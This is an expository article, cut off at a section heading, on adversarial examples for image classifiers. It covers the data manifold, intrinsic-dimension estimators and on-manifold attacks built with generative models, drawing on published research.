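# On-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples and their link to generalization error

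## What are adversarial examples, data manifolds and generalization error?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning classifier misclassifies it even though its true label stays the same. A typical example is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels. A person sees the same picture, but the classifier puts it in a different class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the effect in deep neural networks.

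Researchers can study adversarial examples geometrically. Real images seem to occupy a thin, curved set, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel patterns. An altered image may leave the manifold or stay on it, and these may be different kinds of failure. Finding out requires comparing both with a classifier's generalization error, meaning its ordinary mistakes on new, unaltered data. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

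### Classifiers and test error

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, has 32 by 32 pixels in three channels, or 3,072 numbers. Each image is therefore a point in a space with 784 or 3,072 coordinates. The number of coordinates is called the ambient dimension, d.

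A classifier f assigns a label to every point of that space, including the vast majority, which look like television static. A neural network computes a probability for each class and chooses the class with the highest one. The decision boundary is the set of points where the chosen class changes.

Training adjusts a network's weights, w, to reduce the average of a loss L(f(x), y) over labelled examples. The loss is large when the network gives the true label y of an input x a low probability. A network can reach a low training loss by memorizing its examples, so the more important measure is its generalization error, the expected error rate on fresh data from the same distribution as the training data. (*The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (Melas-Kyriazi, 2020) instead uses the term for the gap between the learned function and the best possible one.) Nobody can compute the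 expected error rate exactly, because nobody knows the distribution, so researchers estimate it by counting mistakes on a test set held back from training. With 10,000 test images and a true error rate of 5%, the standard error of this estimate is only about 0.2 percentage points.

Test error is an average over inputs drawn from the data distribution, so it does not depend on how the classifier labels inputs that have no chance of being drawn.

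### Attacks within a budget

An attacker takes a test input x and adds a perturbation δ. A norm measures the size of δ: the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each channel of each pixel. If every coordinate moves by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The attacker's problem is then

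$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation budget is a proxy for the condition that the true label must not change, but if the budget is too large, the label can change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into uniform grey.

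The loss of a deep network is too irregular a function of the input for an exact solution. The standard approximate method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, for each coordinate, which way to move to raise the loss. Move every coordinate a small step α that way.
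3. Project the result back: trim any coordinate that has overshot the budget or the valid pixel range. Return to step 2 until the rounds run out.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big).$$

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for 40 iterations with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.3. To check whether it was getting stuck at poor solutions, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points were far apart but had very similar losses, so they conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better than PGD.

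Apart from its starting point, PGD uses no information about what real images look like. It is an unconstrained attack (some papers write "regular attack"), limited only by the norm of the perturbation in input space.

PGD also serves as a defence. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training goal with a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta;w),\,y)\Big].$$

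The inner maximization is the attack. The outer minimization is normal training, but on the attacked images, which the developer regenerates against the current weights at each step. This is harder than ordinary classification because the decision boundary has to stay outside a small box around every training point, rather than just pass between the points. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every input.

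Researchers measure a model's robustness by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Ideally this would account for every perturbation within the budget, but no one can search them all. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) therefore note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any measured value is an upper bound, which a stronger attack may lower. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, but even it can overestimate robustness. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a further attack.

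### The data manifold

A winding curve drawn on a sheet of paper is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space. It takes two numbers to locate a point on the sheet, but only one to locate a point on the curve, the distance along it. More generally, a manifold is a set that looks flat when one zooms in far enough and has the same number of independent directions of travel at every point. That number, k, is its intrinsic dimension. If the surrounding space has d dimensions, the manifold's codimension is d − k. For the curve, k = 1 and d = 2, so the codimension is 1.

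At each point of the curve, the tangent direction runs along the curve and the normal direction is perpendicular to it. Because the curve bends, a straight path along the tangent also leaves the curve eventually, so a path must turn with the curve to stay on it.

The manifold hypothesis holds that natural images sit in pixel space in much the same way. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) give the intuition in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. Pixel values chosen at random will practically never form a natural image, so natural images must be extremely sparse. Yet one can always deform a natural image slightly and get another, so they form connected sheets and not isolated dots. The sheets also curve. If they were flat, the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images would be a natural image, and Melas-Kyriazi observes that it is not. *Testing the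 Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives the example of pictures of one solid object taken as the lighting and camera position change. Each picture has thousands of pixels, but a few physical quantities determine every pixel value.

Common datasets have very low estimated intrinsic dimensions. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimate between 7 and 13 dimensions for MNIST and between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on a setting of their estimator.

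| Dataset | Ambient dimension d | Estimated intrinsic dimension k | Codimension d − k |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 771–777 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 3,046–3,059 |

A typical CIFAR-10 image has about two dozen tangent directions and about three thousand normal ones. Rotating a handwritten 7 by a degree or thickening its stroke moves the image in a tangent direction, while adding faint speckle to the black margin moves it in normal directions. On average, more than 99% of the squared length of a random direction in CIFAR-10 space is normal to the manifold. Attackers do not pick directions at random, so this alone does not show whether their examples lie on or off the manifold.

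A class manifold is the part of the data manifold that belongs to one class. An on-manifold adversarial example is one the attacker has constrained to lie on the manifold, or on a model of it, while an off-manifold adversarial example lies away from it. If the starting image is on the manifold, every adversarial example within the budget falls in the epsilon-tube, the set of all points within distance ε of the manifold. For the curve on paper, the tube is a strip, which has area although the curve has none. Likewise, the tube in pixel space has the full ambient dimension although the manifold has zero volume.

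The idea that data lie on a manifold is a working assumption, and researchers dispute what exactly the manifold is. For example, *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) argues that it consists of several disconnected pieces of differing dimension.

### High accuracy, and an error next to every image

Szegedy's group trained two small networks on MNIST, with test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%. For every image they tried, on these networks and on much larger ones, they found a misclassified image close by. On MNIST, an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to reduce the two small networks' accuracy on their own training images to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors on the same images, which suggests that the misclassified points are very close to the original images but very unlikely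 to be reached by chance.

Scale and better architectures have not removed the problem. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% test accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The top model on the leaderboard, trained for robustness with 300 million extra synthetic images, reaches 93.68% test accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, but it is an exception. Across 98 defended models, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack, while the best ordinary classifier scores 99.50% on clean images.

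In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe the adversarial examples paradox, in which the classes seem to be "both well-separated and intersecting everywhere".

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" of input space, so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so dense that one lies near every test image. They compared them to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin turned this comparison into a toy classifier that separates positive numbers from negative ones, and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier gets a perfect test score even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every test point. The example shows that adversarial examples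 can be both rare and close to every test point, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy's group explained adversarial examples only by a general appeal to the high nonlinearity of deep networks.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued almost the reverse, that networks are too linear. Suppose a linear model scores an input by the weighted sum w·x, and an attacker shifts each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then changes by εmd, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and d is the number of coordinates. The change therefore grows with d even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so at ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, the score changes by about 96m.

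If deep networks behave roughly linearly near the data, one large step along the sign of the gradient should fool them too. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this fast gradient sign method produced error rates of 99.9% on a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that misclassified points formed long, continuous stretches along the attack direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. When they trained on such examples, an early form of adversarial training, test error on clean MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. This was a first hint of some link between adversarial examples and generalization, though the robust CIFAR-10 models above showed the opposite result, with lower clean accuracy.

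The linear account has not held up well as a full explanation. Tanay and Griffin object that the score w·x grows with dimension as fast as the attacker's change to it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise of linearity directly and found more nonlinearity along the attack direction than along random ones.

Goodfellow's group also remarked that models built from linear parts work properly only on a very thin manifold around the training data. The idea persisted, and by the time Stutz, Hein and Schiele wrote *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), the common view was that adversarial examples leave the data manifold. Few experiments had tested this view, and some researchers had also found adversarial examples on the manifold.

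Whether adversarial examples contribute to generalization error depends on where they lie relative to the data manifold. An error on the manifold occurs on an input that the data distribution could yield, so it adds at least slightly to the generalization error. Errors off the manifold add nothing, and a classifier could in principle reach a perfect test score while still making all of them. A further question is whether failure on adversarial examples is the same thing as ordinary error, so that whatever lowers test error also removes it.

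## How is the manifold of natural images estimated?

No one can write an equation for the set of natural images, so researchers must infer its shape from samples, such as the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. To study adversarial examples, they estimate the manifold's intrinsic dimension, k, and how far an attack has moved an image from the manifold.

### Dimension from neighbour distances

Most estimators of the manifold's dimension k rely on how volume grows with radius. Doubling the radius of a ball centered on a point of a curve doubles the length of curve inside it. On a surface, it quadruples the area, and on a k-dimensional manifold, it multiplies the volume by 2^k. If the data have roughly even density nearby, the number of data points in the ball grows at the same rate.

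The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (2NN) needs only two distances per image:

1. For each of N images, measure the straight-line distance in pixel space to the nearest other image, r₁, and to the second nearest, r₂.
2. Take the logarithm of the ratio r₂/r₁.
3. Average the logarithms over all N images and take the reciprocal.

$$k \approx \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\,(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

The reciprocal works because the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the k-dimensional ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the ratio of two volumes, μ^(−k), so log(r₂/r₁) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/k. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the two neighbours are at almost the same distance. A mean log ratio of 0.05, or a second neighbour about 5% farther away than the first, gives k = 20.

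Salvatore and colleagues estimate k by fitting a straight line to the distribution of the same ratios on logarithmic axes. Pope and colleagues used Levina and Bickel's older maximum-likelihood estimator, which takes the m nearest neighbours and reduces to the formula above when m = 2. Using more neighbours makes the estimate less noisy, but the extra ones are farther away, where the density may be different and the manifold may have curved. Pope and colleagues give ranges for MNIST and CIFAR-10 because they varied m between 3 and 20.

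### Dimension from variance

The participation ratio uses the covariance matrix of the data, whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along d perpendicular axes:

$$k_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the variance is equal along n axes and zero along the rest, the ratio is n, so it is 1 when a single axis has all the variance.

These axes are straight, so the participation ratio measures how many straight directions the data spread across, while 2NN measures how many directions one can travel in while staying on a curved set. The two can give very different values, as a test case in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) shows. The curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) has one intrinsic dimension, but over a full period it varies equally along all 100 axes, so its participation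 ratio is 100. On this curve, a neighbour-based estimator returned 1.01 and a variance-based one (probabilistic principal component analysis) returned 98.

The participation ratio can also fall below k, because directions with little variance contribute little to it. For example, if one direction of a flat 20-dimensional cloud has ten times the variance of each of the others, the participation ratio is about 7. Uneven variance probably explains why Salvatore and colleagues get lower estimates from the participation ratio than from 2NN on the same photographs. The two estimates are 10 and 21 for CIFAR-10 cats, 11 and 23 for trucks, and about 20 and 45 for scenes such as bedrooms from the LSUN dataset.

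### Why neighbour estimates come out too low

Halving the typical distance between neighbours on a k-dimensional manifold takes 2^k times as many images, which is about a million times as many for k = 20 and about 10^30 times for k = 100. The sample needed for a reliable estimate therefore grows exponentially with k. With fewer images, the neighbours are so far apart that the ball around an image reaches past the edges of the data. Its outer part then holds fewer points than an evenly filled ball would, so the estimate of k is too low.

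Tests on synthetic images whose dimension is known or capped show how large the error is. Pope and colleagues made 10,000 pictures of basenji dogs with BigGAN, a generative network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into an image. They capped the dimension by fixing some of these numbers. With 8 free numbers, the estimate was between 6 and 12, depending on m. With 64, it was between 20 and 32, and the range was the same with all 128. The true dimension may be below the cap, since some inputs may not affect the image, but Stanczuk and colleagues also found a shortfall on synthetic images with exactly 100 dimensions. The maximum-likelihood estimator gave values between 34 and 40 for those images.

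Salvatore and colleagues treat their 2NN dimension estimates as lower bounds for the very large regions that networks assign to a class, but they consider the samples of natural images large enough for a reliable estimate. The basenji test gives some reason to doubt this, because neighbour methods return estimates in the twenties both for data with about 20 dimensions and for data that may have 128.

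*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that a biased estimator cannot safely be used even to rank datasets, although it is often defended as adequate for that. A layer of a typical neural network can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, so it cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the data passing through it. Yet 2NN and maximum-likelihood estimates usually rise over the early layers, so their bias must change from layer to layer. This result concerns representations inside networks, but the same estimators produced most of the published figures for raw images.

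The estimated dimension also depends on the estimator. On CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 7 from a method based on path lengths through a graph of neighbours, 11 from 2NN, 21 from maximum likelihood with five neighbours, and 96 from a variant that corrects for curvature and uneven density. Their 2NN estimate of 11 for the whole dataset is hard to reconcile with Salvatore's estimates of more than 20 for single classes. Near-duplicate images could explain part of the gap, because a tiny r₁ makes a log ratio very large, which lowers the estimate. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods on 6,742 handwritten 1s. Six give estimates between 7.9 and 13.0, one gives 15.4 and one gives 84.7. On 698 pictures of a sculpted face, which vary only in two camera angles and the lighting, the same eight methods give estimates from 3.5 to 25.7.

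### Estimates from diffusion models

Newer methods replace the sparse sample with a model trained on it. A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. In doing so it learns the score, the direction in which the probability density of noisy images rises fastest. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that, for a point close to the manifold and vanishing noise, the score points straight at the nearest point on the manifold. It is then a normal direction, and a way to count normal directions follows:

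1. Take an image x and make 4d copies of it, each with a little random noise. For MNIST that is 3,136 copies.
2. Compute the score at every copy and stack the resulting vectors into a matrix.
3. Find the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the vectors extend along each perpendicular direction.
4. Count the large ones. They correspond to normal directions, and subtracting their number from d leaves k.

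On the synthetic images with 100 dimensions, this procedure returned 100 for one type and 98 for another. On MNIST, its estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, while maximum likelihood gave 13 or 14. As a check, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short code and rebuild it. The rebuilding error was still falling steeply at code lengths near 14 and levelled off around 152.

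Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, get k from the way probability thins out as noise spreads it. Picture an ink line on paper that blurs to a width σ. The ink spreads in one normal direction, so its density on the line falls in proportion to 1/σ. A k-dimensional manifold has d − k normal directions, and the density at a point x on it behaves as

$$\log p_\sigma(x) \approx (k-d)\log\sigma + \text{constant}.$$

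The slope gives k − d, and the FLIPD estimator computes it from a single trained diffusion model. FLIPD gave dimension estimates of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Images | Method | Estimated k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | Maximum likelihood | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues |
| MNIST, digit 1 | Eight estimators | 7.9–84.7 | *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* |
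| MNIST, single digits | Diffusion, counting normal directions | 66–152 | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| MNIST, all digits | Diffusion, FLIPD | about 130 | Kamkari and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | Maximum likelihood | 13–26 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, single classes | 2NN | about 20–24 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, single classes | Participation ratio | about 10 | Salvatore and colleagues |
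| ImageNet, all classes | Maximum likelihood | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues |
| ImageNet, single classes | Participation ratio | about 20 | Salvatore and colleagues |

The tenfold gap on MNIST has at least two causes. Neighbour methods are biased downward, and the two kinds of method measure dimension at different scales. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate the effect of scale with the surface of a thin doughnut, which is two-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional ring from a distance. FLIPD returns 2 or 1 for this surface, depending on the noise level. Neighbouring images in a dataset are far apart, so their distances mostly reflect large variations such as slant and stroke width. A diffusion model at low noise also detects small variations, such as the exact shape of a stroke's edge. The dimension of an image set therefore depends partly on how small a variation one chooses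 to count.

The diffusion figures are also only estimates. With the U-Net, the standard architecture for image diffusion, FLIPD's automatic choice of noise level failed to give sensible dimensions, and Kamkari and colleagues list the dependence on architecture as a limitation. They defend FLIPD on images mainly as a measure of relative complexity. Its rank correlation with compressed file size is between 0.82 and 0.88 on four datasets, while two older estimators reach at most 0.44. They also report that Stanczuk's method, at its recommended settings, returned almost the full ambient dimension on several synthetic mixtures. FLIPD's original proof covered only flat manifolds, an assumption that *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) calls highly unrealistic.

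Estimates of the manifold's dimension, k, can be too high or too low. *Losing dimensions* (2024) describes how diffusion models trained on too little data lose some of the manifold's directions, which makes the estimates too low. *Energy Matching* (2025) argues that diffusion models never learn the score at zero noise, which is where the manifold is. It instead uses a model that assigns each image an energy, low for likely images, and estimates k as the number of directions in which the energy surface is nearly flat. The user still has to choose the threshold for flatness, which differs between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

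Even with the higher dimension estimates, most of a random perturbation is normal to the manifold. If k is 152, an MNIST image has 632 normal directions, which account for about 81% of the perturbation's squared length, compared with 98% or more under the neighbour estimates.

In experiments by Pope and colleagues, ordinary generalization depended on the intrinsic dimension k and very little on the ambient dimension d. They trained a network to tell two dog breeds apart in BigGAN images generated with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. With more free inputs, the network needed more training images to reach a given test error. When they kept 128 free inputs and resized the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, the number of training images needed hardly changed.

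### One manifold or several

A handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1, so the two digits do not fit on a single manifold, which has the same dimension everywhere. Brown et al. hypothesized that images lie on a union of manifolds, and tested whether the classes are separate and whether their dimensions differ.

They tested whether the classes are separate by comparing a single generator with one generator per class, using equal compute. A generator is a continuous function from a connected space of codes to images, and they prove that its output must also be connected. If the classes are separate, a single generator must therefore fill the gaps between them with images that belong to no class, and one generator per class should do better. They scored both options with a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better). On MNIST, the score fell from 19.1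 with a single generator to 13.5 with one per digit, and on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 51.2 to 36.8. Splitting MNIST into ten random groups raised the score to 23.7, so the extra networks alone don't explain the gain. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, splitting by class made the results worse.

They call separation the simplest explanation, but classes joined by thin bridges of rare, ambiguous images would probably produce a similar gain. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a true gap from a very sparse region.

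They estimated dimension by running the maximum-likelihood estimator on each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes on every dataset except SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and varied much less between random subsamples of one class. The estimator's shifting bias could produce some of the spread between classes. But the diffusion estimates, which rest on a different principle, also vary by class, from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9.

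*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, also provides a formal test of the hypothesis. The user sets a maximum dimension, a maximum volume and a limit on how sharply the manifold may bend. The algorithm uses random samples to decide whether some manifold within those limits passes close to the data, as measured by mean squared distance. The answer is correct with a probability the user chooses, though only up to constant factors in the limits. A positive result would mean that the data lie near such a manifold, which is weaker than lying on it.

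### Measuring distance to the manifold

To tell whether a particular altered image has left the manifold, we need to know its distance from the manifold, which k does not give us. Each of the three available methods measures the distance to a substitute for the true manifold.

The first substitute for the manifold is the set of images that a generator G can produce. To measure how far an altered image x is from this set, one searches for the code z whose image G(z) is closest to x and computes the distance ‖x − G(z)‖. Stutz and colleagues did this on FONTS, a dataset they built by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts. They know the generating process exactly, so the manifold is exact too, and the main risk is that the search stops at a suboptimal code and overstates the distance. A learned generator introduces two further errors. It cannot reproduce every detail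 of a real photograph, so even an unaltered image has a positive distance. It also produces images that fall between classes, so a meaningless blend of two digits can have a distance near zero.

The second substitute is a flat patch through nearby data. For EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues took the 50 nearest neighbours of the original image and projected the altered image onto the flat space spanned by the lines from the original to each neighbour. They measured distance from the manifold as the distance between the altered image and its projection. They call this approximation crude. The neighbours are far enough away for the manifold to bend between them, and using 50 of them fixes the dimension in advance. The method therefore counts many on-manifold changes as departures if the true k is nearer 100, and some departures as on-manifold if k is nearer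 10. A large distance also doesn't separate an attack from random noise, because a random perturbation of a 784-pixel image keeps about 97% of its length after its component in a 50-dimensional space is removed.

The third method uses a denoiser, the network inside a diffusion model. Given a noisy image, an ideal denoiser returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by their probability:

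$$D_\sigma(x) = x + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(x).$$

Stanczuk's theorem implies that for small σ the correction points towards the nearest point on the manifold, so the residual ‖x − D_σ(x)‖ can estimate the distance to it. This estimate needs no search and no fixed k, but it depends on σ. If σ is too large, the denoiser averages over a curved part of the manifold and the result falls off the manifold, just as the average of points on an arc falls inside the circle. If σ is too small, the learned score becomes numerically unstable. A natural compromise is to match σ to the size of the attack. For example, a CIFAR-10 perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74 is as long as typical Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.03.

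Two errors remain even at a good noise level. First, *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that as the noise vanishes, the denoised image approaches the manifold of images that the model generates, which may include some that no camera would produce. Second, developers train denoisers on Gaussian noise, but an attacker's perturbation has structure. If the denoiser leaves part of that structure in place, the residual is too small, and an off-manifold image appears to be on the manifold.

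## How are adversarial examples built so that they stay on the manifold?

To make an on-manifold adversarial example, an attacker searches only among images that lie on some model of the manifold. That model may be a generative network, a set of known transformations or a flat subspace, and the choice largely determines what "on-manifold" means in a given experiment.

### The latent-space attack

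Most on-manifold attacks use a pair of networks. An encoder, enc, compresses an image x to a short list of numbers called its latent code, z, and a decoder, dec, turns a code back into an image. The attacker changes the code and lets the decoder draw the picture. Stutz and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta .$$

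Here ζ (zeta) is the change to the code and η (eta) is the latent budget, the largest change allowed to any one number in it. The attack runs much like PGD:

1. Encode the image to get z, and pick a random starting ζ within the budget.
2. Decode z + ζ, run the classifier on the resulting image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to ζ, and move ζ a small step that raises the loss.
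4. Project ζ back into the budget by trimming any number that has overshot. Return to step 2 until the classifier errs or the rounds run out.
5. Decode the final code. The result is the adversarial example.

Step 3 keeps the search on the decoder's output set. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\zeta L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x L ,$$

where J is the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each number in the code. The columns of J are tangent directions of the output set, so multiplying by its transpose discards the part of the pixel gradient that is normal to the set. J changes from point to point, which lets the path turn as the set curves.

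Stutz and colleagues used codes of 10 numbers, a latent budget of 0.3, up to 40 steps and five restarts. They kept every number in the code between −2 and 2. Training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution, which has about 95% of its values in that range, so the decoder is trained on few values outside it. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. On-manifold examples were much harder to find than unconstrained ones.

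### An example by hand

Consider images of three pixels in which the second and third pixels always have the same brightness. These images form a plane, so d = 3, k = 2 and the codimension is 1. Let the decoder be

$$\mathrm{dec}(z_1, z_2) = (2z_1,\; z_2,\; z_2).$$

The matching encoder halves the first pixel and averages the other two. Suppose the classifier computes the score s(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.4 and labels the image correctly when the score is positive. The image (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) has the code (0.2, 0.5) and a score of 0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly.

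The score as a function of the code is 2z₁ + z₂ − 0.4. Its gradient is (2, 1), so the attacker should lower both numbers. With η = 0.2, the attacker starts from ζ = 0 and moves each number by 0.15 per round.

- After the first round, ζ = (−0.15, −0.15) and the score is 0.05, which is still correct.
- The second step leads to (−0.3, −0.3), and the projection trims this to (−0.2, −0.2). The code is now (0, 0.3) and the score is −0.1, so the classifier errs.

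The decoded image is (0, 0.3, 0.3). Its last two pixels are equal, so it lies on the plane.

An unconstrained attacker would lower the first two pixels and raise the third. With a pixel budget of 0.1, this gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.6), which also scores −0.1, while the largest pixel change in the on-manifold attack is 0.4. The classifier's weights on the last two pixels are 3 and −2, so their effects mostly cancel when the pixels move together and add up when they move in opposite directions, which requires leaving the plane.

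Some earlier attacks altered the pixels and then projected the result onto the manifold. In this example, the projection would undo the attack, because the nearest point on the plane to (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) is (0.3, 0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.4.

### Keeping the true label

A path along the manifold can lead from a 5 to a 6, which changes the true label. In pixel space a small perturbation budget guards against this. Distances between codes have no agreed link to what a person sees, so Stutz and colleagues add a condition to their definition: under the true data distribution, the original label y must still be the most probable one,

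$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \quad \text{for every other label } y'.$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities for real images, so Stutz and colleagues instead train a separate encoder and decoder for each class. A decoder trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, whatever code it receives.

We can only assume that the decoder's images are all valid 5s, because it learns from a finite number of 5s and has to generalize to the rest. The attack also searches for codes whose images the classifier does not recognize as 5s, which favors codes that produce badly drawn ones. Random samples from a decoder can therefore look like proper 5s even when the images the attack selects do not.

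The choice of generator also matters. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to rebuild images from codes that follow a simple distribution, but its images tend to be blurry. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. GAN images are sharper, but a GAN has no encoder to turn images into codes. Stutz and colleagues combined the two in a VAE-GAN. They hand-tuned the weight on reconstruction accuracy for each dataset and, on EMNIST, for some individual characters, with values from 2.25 for the digit 8 to 5.6 for the digit 1. The modeled manifold of each class therefore depends partly on such settings.

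### Random search and generation from scratch

The latent-space attack needs gradients from the classifier. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, avoided this by searching at random. They trained a GAN on unlabelled images, plus an "inverter" network to serve as the encoder that a GAN lacks. They drew 5,000 random codes within a small radius of a given image's code, decoded them and checked the classifier's predictions. If no prediction changed, they widened the radius by 0.01 and tried again. Once some codes changed the prediction, they kept the one closest to the original code.

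The method works on any classifier that returns a prediction, including random forests, which have no gradients. It also works on sentences, given a suitable encoder and decoder. But 5,000 samples cover a 64-dimensional code space (the size used for MNIST) very thinly, so the distance the method finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

Zhao and colleagues require only that the classifier's prediction changes, and their method does not ensure that the true label stays the same. On photographs of churches and towers, the changes that switched the prediction from "church" to "tower" included sharpening the roof, narrowing the building and replacing a tree with a tower. In some of these cases, the classifier may have labeled the new picture correctly.

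Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dispensed with the original image. They used a GAN whose generator G takes a class y as well as a code, and trained it together with an auxiliary classifier c that predicts the class of an image. Starting from a random code z⁰ of m numbers, the untargeted version of the attack minimizes

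$$-\max_{y'\neq y}\log f(y'\mid G(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(|z_i-z_i^0|-\eta,\,0)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y\mid G(z,y)).$$

The first term rewards a wrong answer from the target classifier f. The second penalizes codes that move more than a small tolerance η from the random start, which stops the search from ending at the same image every time. The third rewards images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to class y.

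Song and colleagues then checked the labels by paying five workers to judge each image and taking the majority vote. They tested 1,000 images of each digit against each of two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change certain predictions. All the images fooled the classifiers by design. The majority vote matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other, but for the digit 1 it matched only 48.3% and 57.3%. The workers' votes matched 99.6% of the labels on ordinary MNIST images, so most of the mismatches must come from the generated images.

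These results are consistent with the proofs, which cover only small changes to existing images. They show that a class-conditional generator and an auxiliary classifier can fail to preserve the label even when used together. *AT-GAN* (2019) also notes that an image can pass the auxiliary classifier and still look unrealistic to people.

Song's group also tried a variant that adds a little trainable pixel noise to the generated image. The noise can move the image outside the set the generator can produce, so this variant is not purely on-manifold.

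### Known transformations

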